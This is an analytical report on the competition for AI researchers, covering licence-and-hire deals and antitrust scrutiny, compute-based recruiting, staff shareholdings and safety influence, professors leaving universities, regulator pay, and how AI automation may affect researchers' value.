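Most of these payments became public through leaks to the press. Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, differed from the other payments because Meta bought Scale shares. Scale passed the money on to its shareholders, including employees with vested equity, and they kept a stake in the company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence group.

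Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the $14.3 billion was for Wang. If the stake alone was worth $10 billion to Meta, the company paid over $4 billion for him and a few colleagues. The deal also made the stake less valuable, because Scale's customers included Meta's rivals. Google and OpenAI soon cut back their work with Scale, which laid off 14% of its staff the following month.

### Why firms don't just buy the start-up

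The law firm Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) explains that American merger law covers purchases of shares and assets. The authorities review most mergers and acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million before the companies can complete them. Hiring people is not such a purchase, and companies treat a non-exclusive licence the same way. Meta's stake in Scale could avoid the notification rules because they apply to voting shares and Meta's shares carry no votes.

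A full merger review can take a year. By then, much of what a team knows about its experiments would be out of date, and some of its members would probably have taken other jobs. The licence also lets a buyer avoid the start-up's lawsuits, debts and unwanted products. Buyers may therefore have motives other than avoiding review. But the top antitrust official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in March 2026 that the deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

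Besides the missing paperwork, officials worry that a large firm can cripple a young competitor without buying it, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Torys reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador has also suggested that firms may hire people mainly to keep them from rivals. But some of these start-ups probably could not have afforded to keep training frontier models, and a licence fee gives their investors money to put into another company.

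### What competition authorities have done

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, although Microsoft had bought no shares. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger but could not review it because Inflection did too little business there. The European Commission dropped the case after an EU court limited its power to take on such deals. According to the law firm Torys, the Commission now encourages national authorities to refer license-and-hire deals to it.

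The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal in 2024, and the Justice Department looked into Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced wider scrutiny of such deals in January 2026. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged both agencies to review the deals, which they said could raise prices and stifle innovation. By June, Ferguson had told MLex (2026) that the FTC was better at spotting the deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were sufficient.

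The most serious known case concerns Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired Groq's chief executive in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which cites two unnamed people, the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, a Chinese summary of the same report, the department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal, and it may find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

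The maximum penalty for failing to notify a merger was about $53,000 a day in 2025. Over a full year that comes to $19 million, or 0.1% of what Nvidia reportedly paid. Despite the investigation, Nvidia proposed a similar deal in August 2026, according to a headline on 华尔街见闻. It would pay $6 billion to license the models of the start-up Poolside, invest another $1 billion and take on more than 100 of Poolside's employees.

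### Recruiting with compute

A researcher with a good idea needs chips to test it, so a lab can attract her by promising more of them. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, said in 2024 that he had tried to hire a researcher from Meta, who told him to come back when he had 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised that Meta's new group would have the most compute per researcher in the industry. He said recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted to manage as few as possible and have as many chips as possible.

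Promising a researcher the use of chips can cost a lab as much as a very large pay package. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 1,000 chips cost $17.5 million a year. But the lab owns whatever the researcher discovers with them, and she can't take the chips with her if she leaves. If the lab would have spent the money on experiments anyway, it gives up little by letting her choose some of them.

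Labs also have a reason to keep teams small. Unless a lab buys more chips, each new recruit leaves less compute for the others, which makes their jobs slightly worse. If 1,000 researchers share $10 billion of compute, each has an average of $10 million, and hiring another 250 cuts that to $8 million. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its superintelligence organisation but spared TBD Lab, the small group with most of the expensive recruits. In a memo, Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

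A promise of compute is harder to enforce than a salary. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, complaining that his team had struggled to get compute. A researcher who doubts such a promise can ask for a higher salary instead, or choose a lab with a better reputation for keeping its promises.

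### Chief executives as recruiters

Zuckerberg invited candidates to his homes in 2025, wrote to many of them himself and moved the new group's desks close to his own. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a leaked memo that he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to people who had offers from Meta. Chen later said that Zuckerberg had hand-delivered soup to a researcher he wanted to hire, and that Chen himself had started delivering soup to Meta's staff. The Information reported in 2024 that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had phoned an employee who was about to leave for OpenAI and persuaded him to stay.

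Personal recruiting works partly because a chief executive can promise a candidate things that a recruiter can't, such as chips, a senior title or a say in what the lab builds. His attention is also evidence that he will listen to her after she joins, though it can easily fade once he is busy with the next candidate.

### Decisions that depend on one person

A lab may also change its research plans to keep someone. Suppose a leading researcher wants 2% of the lab's compute for a method that most of her colleagues think will fail. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026, that would cost $780 million a year, far more than any pay package she could plausibly get. The lab gains a method that its rivals lack if she is right, but if it agrees only because she might leave, it is in effect spending that money to retain her.

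Labs do not always change their plans to keep a researcher. Jerry Tworek, who led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. Building a programme around one person also puts it at risk if that person leaves. Axios points out that research depends on trust and on teams that work together for a long time, so frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain.

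The need to pay staff also affects how labs raise money. The Information reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had set aside about a tenth of the company, worth $50 billion, for grants to employees. Existing investors have to accept such grants as a cost of competing. Listing on a stock market also helps a lab recruit, because a candidate can compare shares she can sell with an offer from Meta. But Anthropic needs so much money mainly for compute, and pay is only about a tenth of its operating expenses.

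### Pay gaps between colleagues

Hiring one star can raise many other researchers' pay. Suppose a lab has 40 senior researchers on $2 million a year and wants to hire someone for $6 million. If all 40 learn of her pay and get the same, hiring her costs the lab $166 million a year instead of $6 million. Even if only ten get the raise, the cost is $46 million. A lab with many good researchers may therefore be right not to make an offer that a lab with few would make. Amodei cited fairness for not matching Meta's offers to individual employees, but this gives him a financial reason too.

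Meta took the other course, and press accounts in the summer of 2025 described resentment among its existing researchers. OpenAI tried to limit the cost by paying more only to selected groups. In August 2025 it gave special bonuses to about 1,000 research and engineering staff, roughly a third of its workforce, according to The Verge. The bonuses ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. OpenAI paid them over two years, so staff had to stay to collect the full amount.

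### Keeping secrets from the lab's own staff

Anyone who knows a lab's best methods could leave for a rival, so labs limit how many people know them. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic restricted knowledge of its most valuable training improvements to the people who needed it. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its rules on access to sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was part of the project before discussing it in a shared office.

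Limits on what each researcher can see inside the lab also weaken her bargaining position. If she has seen only one of ten important improvements, a rival will pay less for what she knows, and her own lab can pay less to keep her. But the lab loses the suggestions she would have made about the other nine, and two teams may run the same failed experiment without knowing it. Internal secrecy also makes it harder for staff to notice a safety problem in someone else's project.

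### What Anthropic told its investors

Many Anthropic employees joined because of its work on safety. The company warns in its prospectus that if they come to feel it isn't living up to those values, it could face lower morale, departures and trouble recruiting, as Nolan reports. It also warns that limits on skilled immigration could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified employees, and that the government could target its staff with visa actions because of its positions on AI policy. Anthropic had 219 approved H-1B visa beneficiaries between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*.

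This warning in Anthropic's prospectus describes a real constraint. If the company dropped a safety commitment and 100 researchers left for competitors, it would lose their work and much of what they know, and its rivals would gain both. The warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects this to happen. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, and Anthropic's list takes up about 94 pages.

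### Do staff have influence over safety?

The clearest example of staff power came at OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Altman on a Friday, and by Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. He returned four days after the firing, and most of the directors who had fired him left. Investors also put huge pressure on the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), so staff may not have decided the matter alone.

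Staff could credibly threaten to leave because they were nearly unanimous and another employer was ready to hire them. They also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered an upcoming tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. An independent review later found that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The episode is therefore good evidence that staff can force a board to back down, but not that they will do so to make a lab safer.

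Disputes over military work are better evidence that staff act on their values. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when it was competing much harder for AI business.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when the US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use of them, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Its head of robotics resigned over the deal, and hundreds of employees at rival companies signed a letter supporting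 Anthropic's position, according to Meyer, *Mission as Management*, a post on a management blog. Altman soon admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added a limit on domestic surveillance. Many users had also complained, so it is hard to say how much the staff's objections contributed.

Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote through their Class E shares. They can vote on specified governance protections, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), but not on whether to release a model. An independent trust elects most of the directors and is supposed to protect the company's mission, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees could therefore use their vote to weaken an outside check on the company or to strengthen one. At OpenAI, an internal group of staff assesses the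 risks of new models and recommends safeguards, but Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether to release them.

### How shareholdings change the argument

Large shareholdings give staff a financial reason to oppose costly safety measures, even ones they believe are right. Suppose Anthropic delayed a model by three months for safety reasons, and the delay reduced the share price by 2%. At the price on 24 November 2026, the outstanding options and RSUs would lose about $4.6 billion in value. That is an average of roughly $870,000 per employee, although founders and former staff hold some of the options and RSUs.

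People who plan to give their money away still face this conflict. Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), and some employees also plan large donations. Someone who intends to spend $50 million on preventing disease has a moral reason to want a high share price. She may find it easier to defend a risky decision if the money will pay for medicine than if she planned to spend it on herself.

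Anthropic seems to take the problem seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that it has asked candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. But a candidate who wants the job can guess the right answer.

But wealth also makes people freer to object, once they have turned enough of it into cash to live without a salary. Early employees can probably speak most freely because they have the most vested shares, while recent recruits have the most to lose by leaving.

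Some Anthropic staff have spoken openly about AI risk despite large holdings in the company. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over the race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said commercial pressure was one reason companies keep pushing ahead. Anthropic still listed its shares ten weeks later.

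The threat to leave works best when another lab offers what the first one refuses. A researcher who objects to a Pentagon contract can join a company that turned one down, but one who thinks every frontier lab is moving too fast has no better lab to join, and would only speed up whichever rival hired her. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to back an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus suggests why they addressed the government. He concludes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless its competitors do too.

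## What does it do to universities, governments and the rest of the field?

The frontier labs' pay has helped draw well-known professors out of universities, and European regulators can offer senior engineers only a fraction of it. In one large study, students whose universities had lost AI professors later founded slightly fewer AI companies. Outside the labs, AI skills raise advertised pay by about 30%. The competition also has benefits, because know-how spreads when people change jobs, and staff can use money from their shares to fund new companies, charities and even the labs' critics.

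### Professors moving to the labs

Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic recruited more than 80 professors from American universities over several years, according to a count by The Atlantic. 钟 (2026) reports the count in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. The professors came from mathematics, physics, philosophy and economics as well as computer science. The United States has thousands of computer science professors, so 80 is a small share, but the labs mostly want leading researchers.

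The departures seem to have sped up in 2026. According to a July 2026 report by The Information, summarised by 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois had just joined Meta. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had also gone on leave to Google DeepMind in March.

Professors who go on leave can do a department more harm than those who resign, because the university usually holds the post for them and can't hire a permanent replacement. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that he expected most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. The philosopher Ben Levinstein went on leave from Illinois to Anthropic and then decided to stay, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

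Before ChatGPT, many labs let established academics keep a part-time university post so they could go on teaching and supervising students. Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

The loss also affects work that companies have little reason to do. Ruff (2026), in *From Campus to Community Part Two*, points out that open-source software often depends on someone staying at a university for years. Sage Weil worked for years as a graduate student on Ceph, a widely used storage system, and Justin Cappos has built five Linux Foundation projects over more than a decade at New York University. The loss may hurt open AI models in the same way. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model.

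Society also loses independent experts. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study AI's effect on jobs, according to a Washington Post article carried by Jewish World Review. They will produce research for decision-makers in government and business. They may learn more inside a company, which has data on how people use its models, but readers will have more reason to doubt a reassuring result. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

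### Fewer start-ups founded by students

The best study of the effect on students is *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* by Gofman and Jin (2024). They found 211 cases between 2004 and 2018 in which an AI professor left a North American university fully or partly, 149 to take a job in industry and 62 to found an AI start-up. They then asked whether universities that lost more professors later produced fewer founders, using a sample of 504 AI company founders who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

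The size of the effect depended on when the professors left. In the 2022 version of the paper, Gofman and Jin report that when a university's loss of tenured AI professors was one standard deviation higher, nearly 5% fewer AI founders graduated four to six years later. Those founders raised 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less than the average. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, probably because students already enrolled had learned from the professors before they left, while later students never met them. The effect was strongest for students with master's degrees and doctorates, and for departures from the ten best computer science departments.

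Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations.

| Other explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| The best students chose other universities | Departures did not reduce the number of new PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships |
| Students lost the professor's contacts with local investors | The effect was no larger for start-ups in the university's own city |
| The local economy was weakening | 87% of founders started their companies in another city, and the effect was stronger for them |
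| The university was in general decline | Its graduates founded as many other IT companies as before |
| Professors hired their best students | Departures just before graduation, when professors knew the students best, had no significant effect |

These checks make it fairly likely that losing professors was the cause, but the effect is small. The 84 universities produced an average of six AI founders each over nine years, so a 5% fall means less than a third of a founder lost per university. If all 84 had lost professors at the higher rate, there would have been about 25 fewer founders. The departing professors founded 62 start-ups themselves, so the total number of AI start-ups may not have fallen.

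The study's data also end before the current boom. A strong student today may take a lab job paying $700,000 instead of founding a company, whether or not her professor has left. And start-ups are only one measure of what students learn. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, a summary of an early draft, raises the question of whether it matters if a professor leaves completely or keeps a link to the university. The answer would help universities decide whether to allow joint posts.

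### Do professors leave for the pay or the compute?

According to 张, compute has been the main reason for these moves since companies began hiring AI professors about 15 years ago. Gonzalez said that returning to a university to work with graduate students who have little equipment would be very hard after using industry's resources. Professors may prefer to say they left for the chips rather than the money, so their explanations are weak evidence on their own. But a university would certainly find compute harder to match than pay. After adjusting for inflation, it would have to pay one of its best-paid AI professors roughly $750,000 a year more to match Anthropic's average package. Renting 100 chips for her at $2 an hour each would cost $1.75 million a year.

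Ahmed and Wahed provide better evidence that compute matters. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used non-AI conferences to estimate how many AI papers each group would have published without the rise of deep learning after 2012.

| Group | Difference from the estimate, papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
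| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Companies recruit mainly from the top universities, yet those universities published far more, partly by working with companies that had the chips. Universities with less compute and fewer such partners fell behind. This suggests that the loss of professors wasn't the main problem, but it doesn't prove it, because a top university can also replace a professor more easily. The study is also from 2020, when a university could still do leading work on a modest cluster.

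The two studies suggest that high pay and the cost of compute harm universities in different ways. High pay draws professors away from the best departments, and students who come later learn less about AI. The cost of compute shuts weaker universities out of research even if nobody leaves. A public computing centre would therefore help with research, but it wouldn't stop professors from leaving for money.

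Philosophers and most economists don't need thousands of chips, so compute can't explain why they move to the labs. Pay and access to the labs' data are more likely reasons. In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) expect the largest offers to make other technical experts on modest salaries reconsider their careers.

### What regulators can pay

The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but does not regulate them. Both need people who understand how frontier models work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compared base pay at these two bodies with base pay at the labs' European offices and at METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

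| Employer | Senior technical staff | Policy and legal staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 | $49,000–$101,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | Not given |
| Labs in Europe | $241,000–$422,000, and some above $724,000 | $199,000–$290,000 |

The highest technical salary at the AI Office is below the lowest at AISI, and AISI's highest is below the lowest at the labs. These figures exclude equity. The lab figures come from employees' reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, and are less reliable than the two governments' published pay scales. The comparison also slightly understates what AI Office staff take home, because EU officials pay a separate EU tax instead of national income tax and many receive an allowance for living abroad.

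Low pay matters because the EU's rules leave a lot to the labs' judgement. Under the code of practice that most large developers have signed, a lab chooses the tests and safeguards it considers "appropriate" and justifies them to the AI Office. Suppose a lab reports that its model failed a dangerous hacking task. An experienced tester would ask how many attempts the model had and how much compute it could use, since AISI has found that models succeed more often when testers spend more on each attempt. An official who doesn't know to ask may accept a weak test. The AI Office can demand documents, restrict a model's sale and impose fines, but it is unlikely to use these powers well if it can't tell when something is wrong.

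The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and its six units also covered subjects such as robotics. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities, so higher pay would only partly solve it. They also found no clear plan for getting the compute the office would need to run its own tests, while AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

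Paying 100 AI Office specialists as much as METR pays would cost about $19 million more a year, assuming both groups earn the midpoint of their pay ranges. Anthropic spends about that much on its staff in a day. The main obstacle is therefore probably the Commission's pay scale, which applies to all its officials, rather than the total cost.

AISI's experience suggests that a government can recruit from the labs without matching their pay. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some people will accept much lower pay for public work, especially if they have already earned a lot at a lab. But a regulator that depends on such people may struggle to replace them, and officials who hope to work for a lab later may hesitate to be hard on it.

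### Smaller firms and ordinary AI jobs

AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, but firms outside the leading group could still join it. Li and colleagues found that about 3.6% of American firms outside the top tenth for AI job moves entered it in an average year, compared with 1.1% for other jobs. They also found that, among workers who left each of the other sectors, AI workers were more likely than other staff to go to American technology firms. The difference was especially large for manufacturing, healthcare, finance and consumer businesses. Hospitals and carmakers may therefore be training AI engineers who later move to technology firms such as Amazon.

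Competition between labs can also make hiring less concentrated. In 2022–23, Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki Data tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them, according to Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*. Richer rivals have arrived, giving researchers in Europe more employers to choose from, though most are still large American companies.

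Ordinary AI jobs pay well, but far less than frontier labs do. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (*Pay and Beyond*, 2026) studied about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. They counted a job as AI work if it asked for at least one of 279 AI skills. The share of such jobs rose from 1–1.5% before ChatGPT to nearly 3.5% at the end of 2025. Their advertised pay was by then almost 30% higher than that of similar jobs in the same industry and state with the same education and experience requirements, or about $39,000 extra for a job that would otherwise pay $130,000.

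The premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms. This may be partly because these firms can't offer valuable shares and have to put more into salary. The labs' bidding is probably not the main cause of the rise, since demand for AI skills was growing throughout the economy. Few people who adapt existing models for an insurer could get a job at OpenAI, so the insurer doesn't have to outbid OpenAI to hire them.

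Smaller firms also compete on working conditions. Castaneda and colleagues found that advertisements for AI jobs were more likely than others to offer remote work and parental leave, and the difference was largest at small and medium-sized firms. At S&P 500 companies, AI jobs stood out only for language about an inclusive culture, which costs an employer very little. AI jobs were no more likely to offer paid leave or help with tuition. Before 2022, small firms tended to offer benefits instead of high wages, but they increasingly offer both.

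The study covers advertised salaries rather than actual pay. Only about 36% of the advertisements gave a salary, and that figure would not include equity. The study could also overestimate the premium if firms ask for AI skills mainly in jobs that already paid more for reasons the researchers could not measure.

### Does lab pay weaken independent safety research?

Independent safety organisations need many of the same people as the labs, because someone who can build a difficult test for an AI agent can usually also help to train one. METR's base pay overlaps with the labs', but METR has no shares to offer. A senior engineer there on $340,000 gets about a quarter of Anthropic's average package.

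People worried about this note that the independent organisations are small. METR had about 30 employees when Gardhouse and colleagues compared it with the AI Office. If Anthropic hired five of them, METR would lose a sixth of its staff, while Anthropic's workforce would grow by 0.1%. Those five could probably do useful safety work at Anthropic, and would have better access to its models. But the public would lose people who could criticise Anthropic without its permission.

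Others argue that the labs enlarge the field. They pay for safety research that few other organisations would fund, and they train people who may later work elsewhere. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI, and so did Miles Brundage, who started the auditing organisation AVERI after he left. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (经叔, 2026) summarises New York Magazine's October 2026 interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some who leave have turned to independent auditing and public advocacy, and some felt that research on unemployment and social change was better done outside the companies.

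The two positions are compatible if people tend to join a lab early and leave later. A researcher who spends three years at Anthropic and then ten at an independent auditor brings the auditor knowledge it could hardly get otherwise, but the auditor gets none of it if she stays at Anthropic for her whole career. The small independent organisations are probably worse off for now, because the labs' workforces are growing very quickly and unvested shares give staff a strong reason to stay. Counting moves in both directions and recording how long people stayed would settle much of the dispute.

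Former lab staff may also be less independent than they look. Someone who still owns $5 million of Anthropic shares has a financial interest in a favourable audit of Anthropic. An audit organisation can require staff to sell their shares, or keep them from working on audits of their old employer's models.

### Know-how spreads, and students follow the money

When a researcher moves to another lab, the field as a whole can gain even though her old employer loses. Suppose she knows a method that saves 2% of compute, and she moves from a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute to one that spends $5 billion. The first lab keeps saving $200 million a year, and the second now saves $100 million a year that it would otherwise have spent on compute or on finding the method itself. This is good for customers and competitors, but less welcome to people who think AI is already developing too fast,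 because the method also speeds up the second lab.

Li and colleagues found indirect evidence that firms benefit from such moves. When a firm became one standard deviation more central in the network of AI job moves, its value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after they accounted for the size of its AI workforce. This is consistent with recruits bringing knowledge from their old employers, but good researchers may also be quick to join firms that are about to do well for other reasons.

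High pay should also bring more people into the field, though slowly. The economist Richard Freeman showed in the 1970s that more American students chose engineering when starting salaries were high. They graduated about four years later, sometimes after demand for engineers had fallen. The delay is longer for AI researchers because a doctorate takes five years or more and some of the know-how can only be learned inside a lab. High pay also draws away some of the professors who would teach these students. If 80 professors leave who would each have supervised five doctoral students, 400 students need another supervisor.

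### Giving by Anthropic's staff and founders

Some of the money that labs pay in shares will go to charity. Anthropic has offered in job advertisements to match employees' donations of equity. It offered early on to give three shares for each one donated, on up to half of an employee's grant, and later reduced the match to one share for each one donated, on up to a quarter. Under the early terms, an employee who gave away $1 million of shares could direct $4 million to charity.

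Anthropic recorded roughly $2 billion for this matching in the third quarter of 2026. If that amount matched gifts that staff made in the same quarter, they gave between about $670 million and $2 billion themselves, depending on which terms applied. The accounts don't include the names of the charities or the number of employees who took part.

The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are larger but less certain. Gerut puts their combined stake at about $200 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $160 billion, more than a quarter of what Americans gave to charity in 2024. But such pledges usually aren't enforceable, their value changes with the share price, and the founders could take decades to fulfil them.

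Even a little of this money could transform independent safety research. Thirty people at the midpoint of METR's salary range cost about $8 million a year, so $2 billion would pay them for nearly 250 years. But there are few experienced evaluators, so a sudden increase in donations would raise their pay much faster than their number. Donors could do more by paying for training and compute.

Such donations could also make the labs' critics depend on the labs' success, which has already happened to some degree. Gardhouse and colleagues' study received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, whose main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. The study's findings may still be right, and it is critical of the industry. But an evaluator whose budget falls when Anthropic's shares fall has a conflict of interest, even if nobody at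 the company contacts it.

### Do employees with shares speak out?

More than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter on slowing automated AI development. Many of them must have owned shares that could lose value if development slowed, so the letter is evidence that large shareholdings do not stop everyone from speaking out.

But they risked little by signing. Suppose an employee has $10 million of shares, a slowdown would cut their value by 20%, and her signature makes a slowdown more likely by one in 100,000. On average, signing costs her $20. The greater risk was annoying her employer, and signing with a thousand others reduced that risk. The letter also asked for government action that would apply to every company, so it did not require anyone to put their own lab at a disadvantage. Even if every signatory worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, which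 together had nearly 10,000 employees, about eight in nine of those employees did not sign.

Public disagreement with one's own employer is stronger evidence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other leading companies that October, and complicating the companies' negotiations with Washington. Some were among the world's best-paid scientists. They may have felt free to speak because they were already rich and very hard to replace.

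## Will researchers still be paid this much as AI does more of the research?

Researchers' pay will probably stay high as long as AI needs experienced people to direct it, and fall if AI learns to do that too. So far, Anthropic has hired many more researchers while its AI has taken over more of the work. Investors could also end the high pay much sooner by giving the labs less money, even if AI replaced no researchers.

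### More valuable or easier to replace

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how much a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to AI and a lab responds by using 2% more AI per researcher, σ is 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

A simple production function shows why this matters for pay:

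R = √(K × L)

- R is the lab's research output.
- K is the compute it uses for experiments.
- L is its total research labour, which combines H human researchers and A AI researchers.

If AI can do everything a person does, total research labor is the sum of human labor (H) and AI labor (A), so L = H + A. If human and AI labor complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, L = 4HA / (H + A). The 4 makes both cases start from the same L when H = A.

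Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, 100 human researchers and AI that does the work of another 100, and that one more researcher would add $2 million a year in value. Now suppose the AI grows to do the work of 900 researchers and nothing else changes.

| | At the start | Later, as substitutes | Later, as complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research labour | 200 | 1,000 | 360 |
| Research output | 141 | 316 | 190 |
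| Value of one more researcher | $2 million | $0.9 million | $4.8 million |

If AI researchers are substitutes for people, the lab does more than twice as much research but values each person less than half as much, because a thousand researchers now share the compute that 200 used to. The lab would need five times the compute to make her worth $2 million again. If AI researchers are complements to people, each person directs nine of them instead of one, and the lab would lose far more if she left. In this function, more AI lowers her value only if σ is above 2, so a σ slightly above 1 would not hurt her either.

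Both cases may happen, one after the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. As AI improves, it does its tasks more cheaply and takes over some that only people could do before. Suppose a project has ten equal steps and AI learns to do nine almost instantly. A researcher who does only the tenth can finish ten projects in the time one used to take, if the lab has enough compute to run them. Her value rises until AI learns the tenth step, and then it may fall very quickly.

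### Can research labour make up for a lack of compute?

A researcher whom AI can replace keeps some of her value if extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose a lab's labour, human and AI combined, grows tenfold while its compute stays the same. In a standard formula in which compute and labour start out equally important, the value of one more researcher falls by about a third if the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 2, but by 97% if it is 0.5. A researcher gains if AI complements her work, and loses most if AI can replace her and extra labour can't make up for scarce compute.

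It's unclear how far researchers' skill can substitute for compute. Careful researchers can choose better experiments and run them on small models, which saves compute. But the lab eventually has to test ideas at close to full scale, and clever planning doesn't much reduce the compute needed for that.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the paper estimates σ from how much the labs increased their compute per employee in response. Its estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

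They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models, rather than compute in general. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two models explain the same spending differently. Suppose the price of a unit of compute halves, but a near-frontier experiment takes ten times as many units, so it costs five times as much. If the lab then spends a larger share of its budget on compute, the first model implies that it took advantage of cheaper compute, while the second implies that it paid more for experiments it couldn't do without.

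Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
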